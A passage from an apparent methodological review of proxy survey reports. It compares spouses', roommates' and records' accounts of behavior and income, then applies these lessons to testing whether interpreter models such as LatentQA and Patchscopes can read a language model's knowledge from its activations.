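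Proxies did not report more disability than the people concerned in either round. Selection is therefore a likely source of much of the gap in the National Health Interview Survey, although its questions were different. The telephone survey also made no special arrangements for people who could not use a telephone, who resemble the people for whom the health survey accepts a proxy. An experiment cannot randomly assign people to self-report if they are unable to answer. Random assignment can therefore measure only how proxies describe people who could have answered for themselves, which leaves out those who most need a proxy.

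### Comparing the two answers within a couple

The average of proxy reports can match the average of self-reports even if every couple disagrees. If half the wives overstate their husbands' doctor visits by two and the other half understate them by two, the average is still right. To find such errors, researchers have to interview both people and compare their answers.

In a British study that Biggs summarizes, Martin and Butcher collected 1,324 pairs of answers in 999 households. Husbands and wives disagreed in fewer than 10 percent of cases about occupation and about hours worked the previous week (grouped into three categories). One proxy in five admitted not knowing the spouse's income. Answers about income disagreed in over 65 percent of cases when they had to match to within £1 a week, but in 20 percent when the study sorted them into £50 bands. An agreement rate is therefore hard to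 interpret without knowing how close two answers had to be to count as the same.

*Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding* (Schwarz and Wellens, 1994) describes a study in Champaign County, Illinois, that tested whether couples agree more about things they discuss or do together. Researchers interviewed 200 couples by telephone. The average correlations below, between self-reports and proxy reports, also include face-to-face interviews.

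| Subject of the questions | Telephone: more | Telephone: less | Face to face: more | Face to face: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, by how much the partners discussed it | .49 | .41 | .32 | .20 |
| Attitudes, by how much the partners discussed them | .47 | .38 | .60 | .49 |
| Behavior, by how much the partners took part together | .62 | .48 | .78 | .29 |

Agreement was modestly higher when partners discussed a topic more, and the increase was larger with joint participation, particularly in face-to-face interviews. Results for individual questions varied widely around these averages. When partners discussed income more, their reports of it correlated at .88 by telephone but .24 face to face. For days missed from work or school, the face-to-face correlation was −.05 with more discussion and .82 with less. Swings this large suggest the results for individual questions are unreliable.

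Higher agreement about shared activities may partly be projection. Reports of how often a partner ate dinner out correlated at .97 with the partner's own reports when the couple did this together more, and at .66 when they did it together less. But a woman who goes to restaurants only with her husband can give her own count as his. The researchers also didn't choose which couples discussed a subject, so those who did may have agreed more because they were already more alike.

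### What proxies think about while answering

In an unpublished 1993 study reported by Schwarz and Wellens, Bickart, Menon and Schwarz asked respondents to think aloud while describing their own or another person's attitudes to political groups, including labor unions and the Ku Klux Klan. Proxies drew on features of the person described in 37.5 percent of their answers, compared with 14.0 percent for self-reports. They drew on features of the political group in 11.1 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for self-reports. For example, a man asked about his attitude to unions might think of a strike that closed his bus line, while his wife might infer that he likes unions because he is left-wing.

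The difference fits Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett's 1971 theory that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's actions by lasting traits. One reason is that people remember their own doubts and the times they acted differently, which an observer rarely sees. Another is that an observer watches the person, while the person watches the surroundings. Observers also have a motive to see traits, because traits make other people seem predictable.

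A proxy who reasons from the target's traits does not have to project. The wife above may dislike unions and still describe her husband as a supporter. Schwarz and Wellens predicted a different kind of error, in which proxies who derive many answers from one general impression give answers that fit together more closely than the target's own and change less over time.

### Proxy answers fit together too well

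Schwarz and Wellens first tested this on 132 people in a shopping district in Mannheim, Germany. They randomly assigned 65 to rate how much they themselves liked three political parties, and 67 to rate how much their spouses did. The parties were the conservative Christian Democrats and, on the left, the Social Democrats and the Greens.

| Pair of parties | Correlation in self-reports | Correlation in proxy reports |
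|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | −.07 | −.57 |
| Christian Democrats and Greens | −.05 | −.41 |
| Social Democrats and Greens | .37 | .46 |

Respondents' liking for the conservative party was almost unrelated to their liking for the parties on the left. When they described their spouses, however, they tended to report that a spouse who liked one side disliked the other. This difference between self-reports and proxy reports was significant for both pairs of parties that include the Christian Democrats. But 103 of the 132 respondents were women, so the self-reports mostly describe women and the proxy reports mostly describe men. Schwarz and Wellens acknowledge that the men's political views may actually have been more consistent.

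Their next experiment avoided this problem by having both members of 20 couples at the University of Heidelberg describe themselves and each other. It paired eight general questions with specific ones, such as interest in politics with following election campaigns. For six of the eight pairs, the two answers correlated more strongly in proxy reports than in self-reports. The correlation between interest in politics and following campaigns was .71 in proxy reports and .40 in self-reports, the only difference significant at the 5 percent level. The clearest exception was liking for the Christian Democrats and for their chancellor, Helmut Kohl, which correlated at .70 in self-reports and .50 in proxy reports. A test that combined all eight results supported the prediction, but this is weak evidence from a small sample.

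The same couples also reported how much television they and their partners watched on a typical day and how much they had watched the day before. The two figures correlated at .52 in self-reports and .83 in proxy reports. A simple model shows the size of this difference. Suppose yesterday's viewing is a person's usual amount plus an unrelated deviation, and let $k$ be the spread of the deviations divided by the spread of the usual amounts. Then

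$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

A correlation of .52 gives $k = 1.64$, and a correlation of .83 gives $k = 0.67$. Relative to differences between people, the proxies reported about two-fifths as much day-to-day variation as the targets did. Some of the extra variation in self-reports may be error, since people also misremember what they watched. The significance test also overstates the significance of the result, because it treats answers from the same 20 couples as independent.

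In another experiment, 24 Heidelberg students answered direct questions about variation. Some reported their own typical weekly number of snacks, library items used and late arrivals, along with the highest and lowest weekly figures from the past month. The others reported the same figures for their partners. On average, students' highest figures for themselves were 4.38 above their typical week and their lowest were 4.48 below it. For partners, the differences were only 2.87 and 2.81.

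None of these experiments recorded what the targets really did. Researchers often check the quality of survey data by looking for contradictions, and by that standard the proxies who described their spouses as consistently left-wing or right-wing would seem more reliable than the spouses themselves. Schwarz and Wellens therefore reject internal consistency as evidence that proxy reports are accurate. An interpreter's stable, coherent description of a target deserves the same caution, because the interpreter would also produce one if it were describing its own beliefs.

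Consistent answers over time do not show that a proxy is right either. In the disability survey by Lee and colleagues, the answer changed between interviews for 5.7 percent of people when the same proxy answered both times and for 8.2 percent when people answered for themselves both times, a difference that could be due to chance. The answer changed for 11.8 percent when the person answered one interview and a proxy answered the other. Proxies may change their answers less often because they miss real changes that people notice in themselves.

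Selection can also distort comparisons of consistency. Biggs describes repeat interviews in the Current Population Survey, where answers about employment changed in 2 to 4 percent of cases when people reported for themselves both times, and in 6 to 12 percent when two different proxies answered. Among cases where the type of respondent stayed the same, proxy answers were more consistent than self-reports within each class of household member (heads of household, their wives and other relatives). Proxies looked less consistent overall because answers about other relatives were the least consistent and almost always came from a proxy.

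### Time periods, cues and answer scales

If targets also forget individual episodes over time, they should increasingly rely on general impressions, as proxies do, and the two reports should agree more. Schwarz and Wellens tested this in a larger survey of couples. They had hoped to recruit 200 couples from the 1,200 respondents to another survey, but very few respondents volunteered after hearing that the study would assess agreement between partners. After approaching people from several more surveys, Schwarz and Wellens obtained questionnaires from 271 couples, who had lived together for 16 years on average. These couples were self-selected, and their reports agreed more than those in other samples.

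The couples reported how often they and their partners read books for pleasure, missed work through illness and ate in restaurants. Different couples answered for different periods. The table gives the correlation between self-reports and proxy reports, with the number of couples in brackets.

| Activity | Recent period | Longer period | Typical period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for pleasure | .14 (48) | .84 (54) | .40 (48) |
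| Missing work | .17 (36) | .95 (50) | −.05 (36) |
| Eating out | .66 (50) | .59 (58) | .52 (52) |

The questionnaire compared last week with last month for eating out, but last month with last year for reading and missed work. Schwarz and Wellens discuss the reading and missed-work results as if those questions had also compared a week with a month. They suggest that couples agreed about eating out, even for the past week, because the couples usually ate out together.

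The increase from .14 to .84 fits the prediction, but a longer period can also raise a correlation by itself. Over one month, most people may miss no work or just a day, so small errors obscure the differences between couples. Over a year, if someone was off sick for ten weeks, even a partner with a vague memory of it will report a large number. The results for typical periods are harder to reconcile with the theory. Answers about what someone usually does should rely most on general impressions and so agree most, but they agreed much less than answers about the past year. Schwarz and Wellens suggest that people agree best when they combine a general impression with some remembered episodes, and leave this idea for later research.

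Schwarz and Wellens still conclude that proxies cause the least trouble when a survey asks about long or distant periods. This advice is based on only two of the three activities. High agreement over a year could also mean that both partners are guessing from the same impression, and Schwarz and Wellens say their data cannot show whether the agreement reflects higher accuracy.

Another part of the survey tested whether partners agree more when both think about the same kind of information. Before reporting how often someone had arrived late, some people listed circumstances that might cause lateness, and others said whether the person was the type who is often late. Matching cues did not reliably raise agreement. When both partners thought about circumstances, their reports of lateness correlated at −.06. When both thought about the type of person, the correlation was .96, compared with .93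 without any cue. For newspaper reading and drinking, agreement was highest without cues, at .73 and .81. Each figure comes from 30 to 59 couples. Two people thinking about circumstances may think of different ones, and Schwarz and Wellens advise against cues until researchers understand them better.

A wife may know that her husband watches a lot of television but not whether he watches 8 hours a week or 20, so the answer scale in a survey can influence her estimate. Schwarz and Wellens gave some people a scale that ran from "up to 2 1/2 hours" to "more than 10 hours", and others a scale whose lowest option was "up to 10 hours". With the low scale, 30.5 percent of self-reports and 34.2 percent of proxy reports put weekly viewing above 10 hours. With the high scale, the figures were 54.5 and 60.1 percent. People seem to assume that the middle of a scale represents normal behavior. The scale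 shifted self-reports and proxy reports by similar amounts, so comparing the partners' answers would not have exposed the error.

### Paired cognitive interviews

In a paired cognitive interview, two members of a household answer the same questions separately and then explain how they arrived at their answers. Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies*, describe how the Census Bureau used the method to test questions for two supplements to the Current Population Survey. They interviewed 21 pairs about volunteering and civic life, and 14 about computers and the internet. About half the pairs were relatives or partners, and the others were roommates, housemates or friends.

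The interviewers asked people to explain their reasoning and to say how difficult each answer was and how confident they felt about it. An interviewer who talks to both people can explore a disagreement in the second conversation, as long as the interviewer does not reveal the first person's answer. Interviews on separate days are easier to arrange, but the first person can tell the second what to expect. Katz and colleagues also learned to check both people's eligibility, because one member of a pair sometimes described the other wrongly during recruitment.

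Exact matches became rarer as the questions allowed more possible answers:

| Type of question | Exact matches | Exact or near matches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36–100% | not applicable |
| Rating scale | 23–55% | 54–87% |
| Number | 21–30% | 41–44% |

Questions about email and text messaging had some of the highest match rates. Fewer than half of the pairs gave matching answers about whether someone had looked at health records online, or about hours spent volunteering. Pairs of roommates or friends matched slightly more often than pairs of relatives or partners. Katz and colleagues attribute this to the survey's topics, which were mostly easy to observe and not very sensitive.

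The samples are too small for precise rates. With 14 pairs, five matches give 36 percent, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce five or fewer matches about a fifth of the time. High rates can also come from base rates, since a proxy who assumes that everyone uses email will usually be right. Statisticians often allow for such matches with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

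Here $p_o$ is the observed match rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Suppose targets and proxies each say yes 90 percent of the time and their answers match in 90 percent of pairs. Then $p_e = .9^2 + .1^2 = .82$, and kappa is only .44. Kappa does not correct for projection when the proxy and target have similar habits.

The explanations people give in these interviews can show how a proxy reached an answer, which match rates cannot. Two roommates may both say yes, but one who explains "I see him texting all day" is relying on observation, while one who explains "everybody texts" is relying on a base rate. Proxies' own sense of how well they are doing is less useful. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them suggesting that proxies who find a question easy may be no more likely to match the target. Biggs mentions that a target who is in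 the room during an ordinary interview may tell the proxy what to say, so that both reports come from the target.

When a proxy and the absent person give different answers, the difference alone doesn't show who is wrong. In an experiment from the early 1980s that Biggs summarizes, interviewers asked students living away from home and someone in their parents' household the same questions about the students' jobs. In a quarter of cases, the person at home did not report wages that the student did, while the reverse happened in less than 3 percent. The study had only 167 matched records. The families probably did not know about the jobs, but the researchers could not confirm this without pay records.

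## Checks of proxy reports and self-reports against records

Pay records would have shown whether those families had missed real jobs. In a record check, researchers compare survey answers with evidence that does not depend on the respondents' memory or honesty, such as an agency's payment files, a medical provider's notes or a computer log. They check both self-reports and proxy reports this way, so a record check can show that the target was wrong and the proxy right.

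The result depends on whose answers the researchers check. Suppose they interview only people who received unemployment benefits according to the files. The only mistake these people can make is to leave the benefits out. If the researchers instead look up only people who said they had received benefits, the only mistake they can find is a false claim. Jeffrey Moore's study in *Proxy Reports* used a full design, which compares answers with files for everyone in the sample. Each answer then falls into one of four groups:

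| | Record: yes | Record: no |
|---|---|---|
| Report: yes | $a$ | $b$ |
| Report: no | $c$ | $d$ |

From these counts Moore calculated three error rates:

$$\text{underreporting} = \frac{c}{a+c}, \qquad \text{overreporting} = \frac{b}{b+d}, \qquad \text{misclassification} = \frac{b+c}{a+b+c+d}$$

An underreport omits something that is true of the target. It can result from own-belief substitution, as when a woman who has never drawn benefits assumes that her husband hasn't either, or from ignorance, forgetting or embarrassment.

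### Moore's check of benefit reports

Moore used the first two interviews of the 1984 SIPP panel, which began in October 1983, with each interview covering the previous four months. He obtained payment files for eight benefit programs in Florida, New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Software matched the files to the survey by name, address, social security number and date of birth. Moore left out children under 15, about 350 adults who refused to give their social security number, and about 500 others without data for all eight months. He also dropped New York from the analysis of state-run programs because of problems with the state's own files. About 7,550 people remained for the four federal programs and 5,200 for the four state ones.

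Matching can introduce errors of its own. If the software attaches a man's payments to his wife, correct answers about both of them count as mistakes. Moore had doubts about 64 of the 491 matches for unemployment insurance.

In the first interview, 1.7 percent of proxy reports about social security were wrong, compared with 2.5 percent of self-reports. These rates aren't directly comparable, because reporters make many more mistakes about people who receive a benefit than about people who don't, and 24 percent of the people who answered for themselves received social security, compared with 10 percent of those with a proxy. Moore therefore separated omissions from false claims. The table gives the share of recipients whose benefits the first interview missed, with the number of recipients in brackets.

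| Program | Self-reports | Proxy reports |
|---|---|---|
| *State-run* | | |
| Aid to Families with Dependent Children | 47% (94) | 77% (22) |
| Food stamps | 25% (184) | 36% (36) |
| Unemployment insurance | 41% (151) | 55% (68) |
| Workers' compensation | 45% (32) | 73% (15) |
| *Federal* | | |
| Civil service retirement | 16% (63) | 17% (6) |
| Social security | 6% (1,230) | 10% (238) |
| Supplemental Security Income | 26% (90) | 24% (29) |
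| Veterans' benefits | 18% (107) | 17% (42) |

Proxy reports had more omissions than self-reports in both interviews for six of the eight programs, but the difference was statistically significant both times only for Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Self-reports contained more false claims in both interviews for five programs, though the difference was significant both times only for social security. False claims were rare, at about 2 percent or less.

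Moore then examined conditions that should be especially hard for proxies. He compared reports on four months earlier with reports on the previous month, and households of three or more people with smaller ones, where a proxy has fewer people to report on. Neither comparison showed a consistent extra disadvantage for proxies. He concluded that the evidence against proxies was weak, and that the high error rates among all respondents mattered more. When someone joined or left a program during the months covered by one interview, both proxies and self-reporters failed to report the change more than half the time.

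He suggests, based on small qualitative studies of SIPP interviews, that neither kind of respondent really searches their memory. Both estimate from partial knowledge and unreliable rules of thumb, so the target doesn't use their better knowledge.

The figures for the state-run programs are less reassuring than this conclusion. Most of those tests included at most a few dozen recipients with a proxy, so even a large difference could easily fall short of statistical significance. Moore suggests that consistent patterns may be a better guide than individual tests, and proxy reports had higher omission rates than self-reports in all four state programs in both interviews. Weighting each program by the number of recipients who answered for themselves gives average omission rates in the first interview of 36 percent for self-reports and 53 percent for proxy reports.

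This still doesn't prove that the proxies caused the extra omissions, because Moore could not assign reporters at random. People who are hard to find at home may have irregular benefits that they would have misreported too. He also did not separate proxies who received the same benefit from those who did not, so we can't tell from his results how many omissions came from own-belief substitution.

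Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2023), in *What leads to measurement errors*, repeated the check by linking three surveys to New York State's payment records for 2007 to 2012. SIPP missed food stamps for 18 percent of recipient households, the American Community Survey for 25 percent and the CPS for 37 percent. For cash assistance, the figures were 46, 59 and 59 percent, respectively.

Only the SIPP data identified proxy interviews. After adjusting for household characteristics, Celhay and colleagues found that proxy interviews omitted food stamps 4.3 percentage points more often than other interviews and cash assistance 1.4 points less often, but neither difference was significant. These estimates are too imprecise to support their conclusion that proxy interviews are no less accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval for food stamps runs from about 1 point fewer omissions to 10 points more,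 and the overall omission rate was only 18 percent.

### Omissions and reluctance

In the experiment with students living away from home, families left out jobs far more often than they added them, judged by the students' own reports. Biggs gives two findings that fit with families not knowing about minor jobs. Families were more likely to mention jobs with higher pay and longer hours. When they knew about a student's main job, they gave details such as hours and hourly pay only 75 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the students.

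Proxies also leave more questions unanswered. Biggs summarizes an early test of the SIPP questionnaire in which 23 percent of proxies gave no hourly wage, compared with 5 percent of people answering for themselves. A missing answer is less harmful than a wrong one because researchers can see that it is missing, whereas they could not tell from the answers alone which proxies in Moore's study had wrongly said no about a benefit.

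People can also omit things they know about themselves. Berk, Horgan and Meyers (1986) compared answers from a national household survey with a survey of the respondents' medical providers. Judged against the providers' information, proxies did not misreport more overall than people reporting on themselves. Proxies were about as accurate on mental illness and more accurate on physical conditions that carry a stigma, perhaps because a proxy has less reason to hide a condition than the person who has it.

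Self-reports of mental illness can be very incomplete. Psychiatric News (2014) describes a Johns Hopkins study that compared 1,071 middle-aged and older adults' accounts of past conditions with diagnoses from records going back 24 years. Among those with a recorded mental illness, 81 percent underreported it, versus 13 percent for general medical conditions. People may have been embarrassed, forgotten an episode from decades earlier, or never learned that their symptoms met the criteria for a diagnosis.

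Proxies may also be more candid about failures to do something admirable. *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* cites a 2005 study by Highton, who found lower election turnout in CPS proxy reports than in self-reports. Highton argued that proxies felt less pressure to claim that the other person had voted.

### Earnings, marriage and tax records

*Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?* (Tamborini and Kim) compares survey earnings with federal tax records. It links participants in the 2004 SIPP panel to their W-2 forms, on which US employers report wages, and calculates each person's error as survey earnings minus earnings in the tax records. Proxy interviews added no substantial bias for married people, but they lowered the reported earnings of single women.

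This fits the idea that spouses know each other's pay because they manage money together, whereas a single woman's proxy may be a parent or roommate who has never seen her payslip. Undervaluing of women's work, which Tamborini and Kim also considered, would not alone explain the result, because it should have affected married women too. An average over all proxies would have hidden the difference, which may be one reason earlier studies of earnings disagreed.

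*Differences Between Household Income from Surveys and Registers* compared household incomes in an Austrian survey with official registers and found that the odds of underreporting rose with the number of proxy interviews in a household. A proxy who overlooks one person's second job lowers the household's reported total.

People sometimes report their own earnings fairly accurately. *Validating Earnings in the German National Educational Panel Study* compared adults' reports with the notifications that German employers must send to the social security system. The average difference was less than 10 percent of median earnings. A self-report may therefore be accurate enough to show that a proxy's answer was off by half, but it can't show which of two answers a few percent apart is right.

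### Couples whose searches a computer logged

The vacation experiment by Bickart and colleagues avoids the problems of matching and selection because a computer logged the behavior and everyone reported on both partners. The results cover 90 couples, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of two question wordings, asking people either to count or to estimate the options each partner had examined.

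| | Asked to count | Asked to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Options opened, according to the log | 26.5 | 27.7 |
| Average self-report | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Average report about the partner | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Correlation of self-report with log | .64 | .64 |
| Correlation of report about partner with log | .49 | .17 |

People who counted underestimated their partner's total by 15 percent on average. Those who estimated were only 4 percent too high, but their answers did little to distinguish partners who had opened many options from those who had opened few. The abstract's description of counting as less accurate is true only of the average. In this experiment, the estimates were better for finding a population's total, and the counts were better for comparing individuals.

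Reporters probably undercount because they include only the episodes they know about and can recall. Couples who talked for ten minutes while planning the trip underreported less than those who thought alone and then talked for five minutes, but their reports about individual partners were not significantly more accurate.

Bickart and colleagues also asked people how they had arrived at their answers about activities, one of the three kinds of option. For answers about their partner, 29 percent mentioned something from the conversation, 17 percent said they had guessed, and 16 percent had started from their own figure, for example by reasoning that the partner had looked at more activities than they had. The last group is direct evidence of anchoring, and more people may have anchored, because people can start from their own figure without noticing or mentioning it.

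Self-reports were better than partners' reports here, with correlations of .64 and .34 across both wordings. However, the partners had searched separately, and each had only a few minutes to learn what the other had done.

A second experiment covered familiar behavior. Forty pairs of student roommates kept diaries for a week, then reported how often they and their roommates had done things such as brushing their teeth or watching television. Self-reports were closer to the diaries than reports about the roommate for all nine behaviors, whether the question asked for a count or an estimate. When it asked for a count, the average error for brushing teeth was 8 percent in self-reports and 31 percent in reports about the roommate. For drinking from a water fountain, the errors were 15 and 91 percent.

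The diaries are a weaker standard than the computer log. The people who reported on themselves had also kept the diaries, and writing something down helps people remember it. The estimate question also asked about a typical week, while the diary covered one specific week, so even a perfect estimate could appear wrong.

Roommates who were closer to each other gave better estimates but not better counts. Bickart and colleagues suggest that closeness provides general knowledge of someone's habits rather than memories of particular occasions. Being present for more of the roommate's behavior made no significant difference.

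### Recordings of daily behavior

A fair comparison of people's self-knowledge with what others know about them requires a standard that comes from neither. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl had participants wear a pocket-sized recorder that captured sounds from their daily lives over four days. They measured how often participants did things such as talking, laughing or arguing, and compared the results with ratings by the participants and by their closest friends and relatives.

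On average, close others predicted participants' daily behavior as accurately as the participants did. Accuracy varied by behavior for both, and each rating often added information that the other lacked. For example, a man may know how much he talks when his girlfriend is not around, while she may pay more attention than he does to how often he laughs.

Outsiders did better here than in the vacation experiment. Vazire and Mehl chose people who knew the target well and asked about everyday behavior, so the observers had years of evidence, whereas couples in the vacation experiment had to report on 20 minutes they had not seen. The recordings are also limited, because a microphone picks up only behavior that makes a sound, which other people are also likely to notice.

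Earlier studies reviewed by Vazire and Mehl show that whether self-reports or other people's reports are more accurate can depend on what they are checked against. When researchers checked them against behavior observed in laboratories, other people's ratings were often more accurate. In one study by Levesque and Kenny, strangers who had met people only briefly predicted their outgoing behavior better than the people themselves did, with average correlations of .65 and .39. When Shrauger and colleagues asked people to predict events in their own lives and checked with the same people six months later, the self-predictions were more accurate than those of close others. But the same self-image can influence both the prediction and the later report. Someone who thinks of himself as funny may predict that few of his jokes will fall flat and later remember few that did.

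Rohrbaugh and colleagues had patients with heart failure and their spouses rate how well the patients could cope. The spouses' ratings helped predict which patients survived the next four years, beyond what the patients' own ratings predicted.

### When a self-report can serve as the standard

Opinions and expectations can't be checked against a record such as a payment file. The best available standard for what a man thinks of labor unions, or whether he expects to retire early, is usually his own sincere answer in private. He may still change his answer to please an interviewer, and it may depend on the wording of the question. But his wife can't have better access to his opinion than he does, so a difference between their answers is mainly evidence of error in hers. For such questions, the regression weight $b_T$ comes close to measuring accuracy.

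Both a person and their proxy can misremember the person's past behavior, income and past states of mind. A woman's account of how sad she feels today is strong evidence, but the Johns Hopkins results suggest that her account of whether she was ever depressed is not. To check such reports, researchers need a record or, when the target is a language model, knowledge that they trained into it.

*Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* recommends accepting proxy reports on objective, observable matters and treating them with caution on private ones. Self-reports are therefore the best standard for private matters, where proxies do worst, but they need checking on observable matters, where proxies do well, and this is a problem for studies without records.

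Agreement between partners is still less informative when they make the same errors. A husband and wife can both forget the same payments, or both prefer not to mention them. Celhay and colleagues found that both are likely sources of error. In the CPS and the American Community Survey, each month since the last payment raised the chance of an omission by 3 to 4 percentage points. Recipients were also more likely to leave benefits out in areas where few households received them, but only when they spoke to an interviewer instead of filling in a form by mail, which Celhay and colleagues read as a sign of stigma.

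Conversation can also give two people the same wrong memory. Bickart and colleagues found that when they asked for counts, reports about the partner were not significantly less accurate than self-reports. They suggest that both partners may have relied on a shared memory from the planning conversation. If the couple never discussed half the restaurants the man had looked at, both may leave them out.

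Moore's figures for unemployment insurance show how much overlapping omissions can raise agreement. Suppose recipients omit the benefit 41 percent of the time and their spouses omit it 55 percent of the time. If the omissions are unrelated, the two answers match in about 49 percent of couples. If the omissions overlap as much as possible, the answers match in about 86 percent, even though neither partner is more accurate.

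For numerical answers, let $c$ be the error that both people share, and let $u$ and $v$ be their separate errors. Then

$$p = r + c + u, \qquad s = r + c + v, \qquad p - s = u - v$$

The shared error drops out of the difference, so researchers who compare only the two answers can't see it. If the errors are unrelated to the record and to each other, and the separate errors have the same variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlations are

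$$\mathrm{corr}(p,s) = \frac{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(p,r) = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If a proxy report and a self-report each equal the record plus an independent error, and the record and both errors have variance 1, the reports correlate at .50 with each other and at .71 with the record. Adding another independent error of variance 1, shared by both reports, raises their correlation with each other to .67 and lowers each one's correlation with the record to .58.

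## Experiments in which the interpreter and the target know different things

If researchers train the target on new facts and keep those facts out of the interpreter's training, the interpreter can state them only by reading them from the target's activations or by guessing. Li and colleagues designed tests of this kind because they suspected that interpreters could pass existing tests without learning anything about the target.

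### Fact questions that need no activations

Earlier papers tested interpreters on general knowledge. For example, the target reads a short passage that mentions New Zealand, and the interpreter receives the target's activations and completes the phrase "The official currency of". Li and colleagues repeated six tasks of this type, each with 36 to 1,344 questions. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

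The experiment compared two interpreters. The first, a copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained with the LatentQA method, received the activations of every token in the passage. The second was Patchscopes, which uses a copy of Llama without this training and the activation of a single token. Patchscopes inserts that activation into each of the model's 32 layers in turn, and its answer counts as correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the right word. The no-access baseline was an ordinary copy of Llama that read the passage itself.

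| Question about | Trained interpreter | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 31% | 82% |
| The country a food comes from | 45% | 21% | 58% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 41% | 59% |
| An athlete's sport | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| The company behind a product | 67% | 32% | 67% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 28% | 43% |
| Average | 64% | 38% | 64% |

The trained interpreter did significantly better than the baseline on the two athlete tasks and significantly worse on food, but their averages were the same. With another model, Ministral, the baseline averaged 68 percent and the trained interpreter 61 percent. The Patchscopes scores were unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the test one input at a time instead of in parallel, the average rose from 38 to 49 percent.

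Even a perfect interpreter would not have beaten the baseline on these tasks, although Li and colleagues expected an interpreter with privileged information to do so. The target, the interpreter and the baseline all started as the same model, and Li and colleagues graded their answers against the real currencies instead of the target's own answers. An interpreter with complete access to the target would have repeated the target's mistakes and also scored about 64 percent. The trained interpreter never saw the passage, so it must have learned from the activations which country or athlete the passage was about. The scores can't show whether it then used the target's knowledge or its own.

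Using a different model as the interpreter should separate the interpreter's knowledge from the target's. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's activations, but it scored 20 percent or less on every task. Given activations from a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the country of origin. Ministral did not recover the subject of the passage, so its errors reveal little about whose knowledge it was using.

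### Recovering the text from the activations

An interpreter can answer correctly by working out what the target read and then using its own knowledge, as an ordinary model would if given the passage. Researchers call this text inversion. To test whether it could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained separate models on 8.8 million unrelated passages to rebuild text from activations.

Text rebuilt from the activations of every token matched the original almost word for word. It scored 95 on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Text rebuilt from one token's activation scored only 6 to 13. It kept the topic and sentence structure but changed the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005."

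Li and colleagues then gave the rebuilt passages to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 64 percent on the six tasks. It scored about 30 percent when the passages were rebuilt from a single activation. Patchscopes scored 38 percent with 32 tries and about 10 percent with one. They conclude that inversion always beats Patchscopes when both use a single layer, but their figures include exceptions. The trained interpreter still beat inversion on the two athlete tasks, 68 to 58 percent and 83 to 76 percent.

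These results show that text inversion can produce most of the scores, but not that the interpreters work this way. The distinction matters less than it may seem to someone studying the target, because they already have the passage and could get any answer that depends only on it from an ordinary language model.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) openly uses text inversion as a method. One model rebuilds the text from the activation of its last token, and a separate model answers questions using only the rebuilt text. Training rewards reconstructions for supporting correct answers and for matching names and numbers. The trained system then scored 61 percent on questions about short texts that Llama had read, compared with 49 percent for the best interpreter that answers directly.

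This design lets people inspect the intermediate text. If the answer gives the wrong date for an awards ceremony, they can see whether the date was already wrong in the reconstruction. But the model that rebuilds the text is also a language model and can fill a gap with a plausible date of its own. The method is also unlikely to reveal what the target knows beyond the text, because its training penalizes names and numbers that the text does not contain.

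### PersonaQA

PersonaQA tests knowledge that the text does not contain. Li and colleagues' original dataset has 250 biographies and 250 interviews, written by language models, for each of 72 invented people. The researchers trained copies of Llama on three versions of this material.

In the name-typical version, each person's attributes match what the name suggests. Mohammad Aziz, for example, comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and follows cricket. In the shuffled version, the attributes move between people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and prefers skiing. In the invented version, neither the names nor the attributes exist outside the dataset, as with Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

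During the test, the target reads only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the interpreter has to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for". The interpreter has not seen any of the biographies. The next table gives the trained interpreter's scores. For the last column, Li and colleagues used the target that had learned the shuffled facts but graded the interpreter against the name-typical ones.

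| Attribute | Name-typical target | Shuffled target | Invented target | Shuffled target, name-typical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 0% | 94% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Music genre | 33% | 6% | 0% | 49% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 0% | 36% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 0% | 42% |

A person's name is a strong clue to their country. An ordinary Llama that received only the name and the question scored 36 percent on country, even though its answers often did not reach the country within 20 tokens. The name-typical scores alone therefore do not show that the interpreter read the target's knowledge of these people.

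The shuffled target supplies disagreement items, which the earlier tasks lacked. The interpreter gave the country the name suggests 94 percent of the time and the country the target had learned 3 percent of the time. This looks like almost complete own-belief substitution, and Li and colleagues conclude that the interpreter relied on its own knowledge.

The interpreter may instead have read an old association from the target's activations. The target is also a Llama model, so before its extra training it presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan too, and some of that association may survive. In the regression's terms, the interpreter's own answer and the generic estimate are the same here, so these data can't separate them. Either way, the interpreter failed to report what the researchers had taught the target.

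When Li and colleagues asked the target to complete sentences about the invented people, it gave the right words 50 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, so the zeros for the invented version were not caused by the target failing to learn. But the interpreter would have had to produce "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered. The activations also may not have contained the facts, because a model does not need to recall someone's favorite drink while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

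### Teaching the facts to the interpreter

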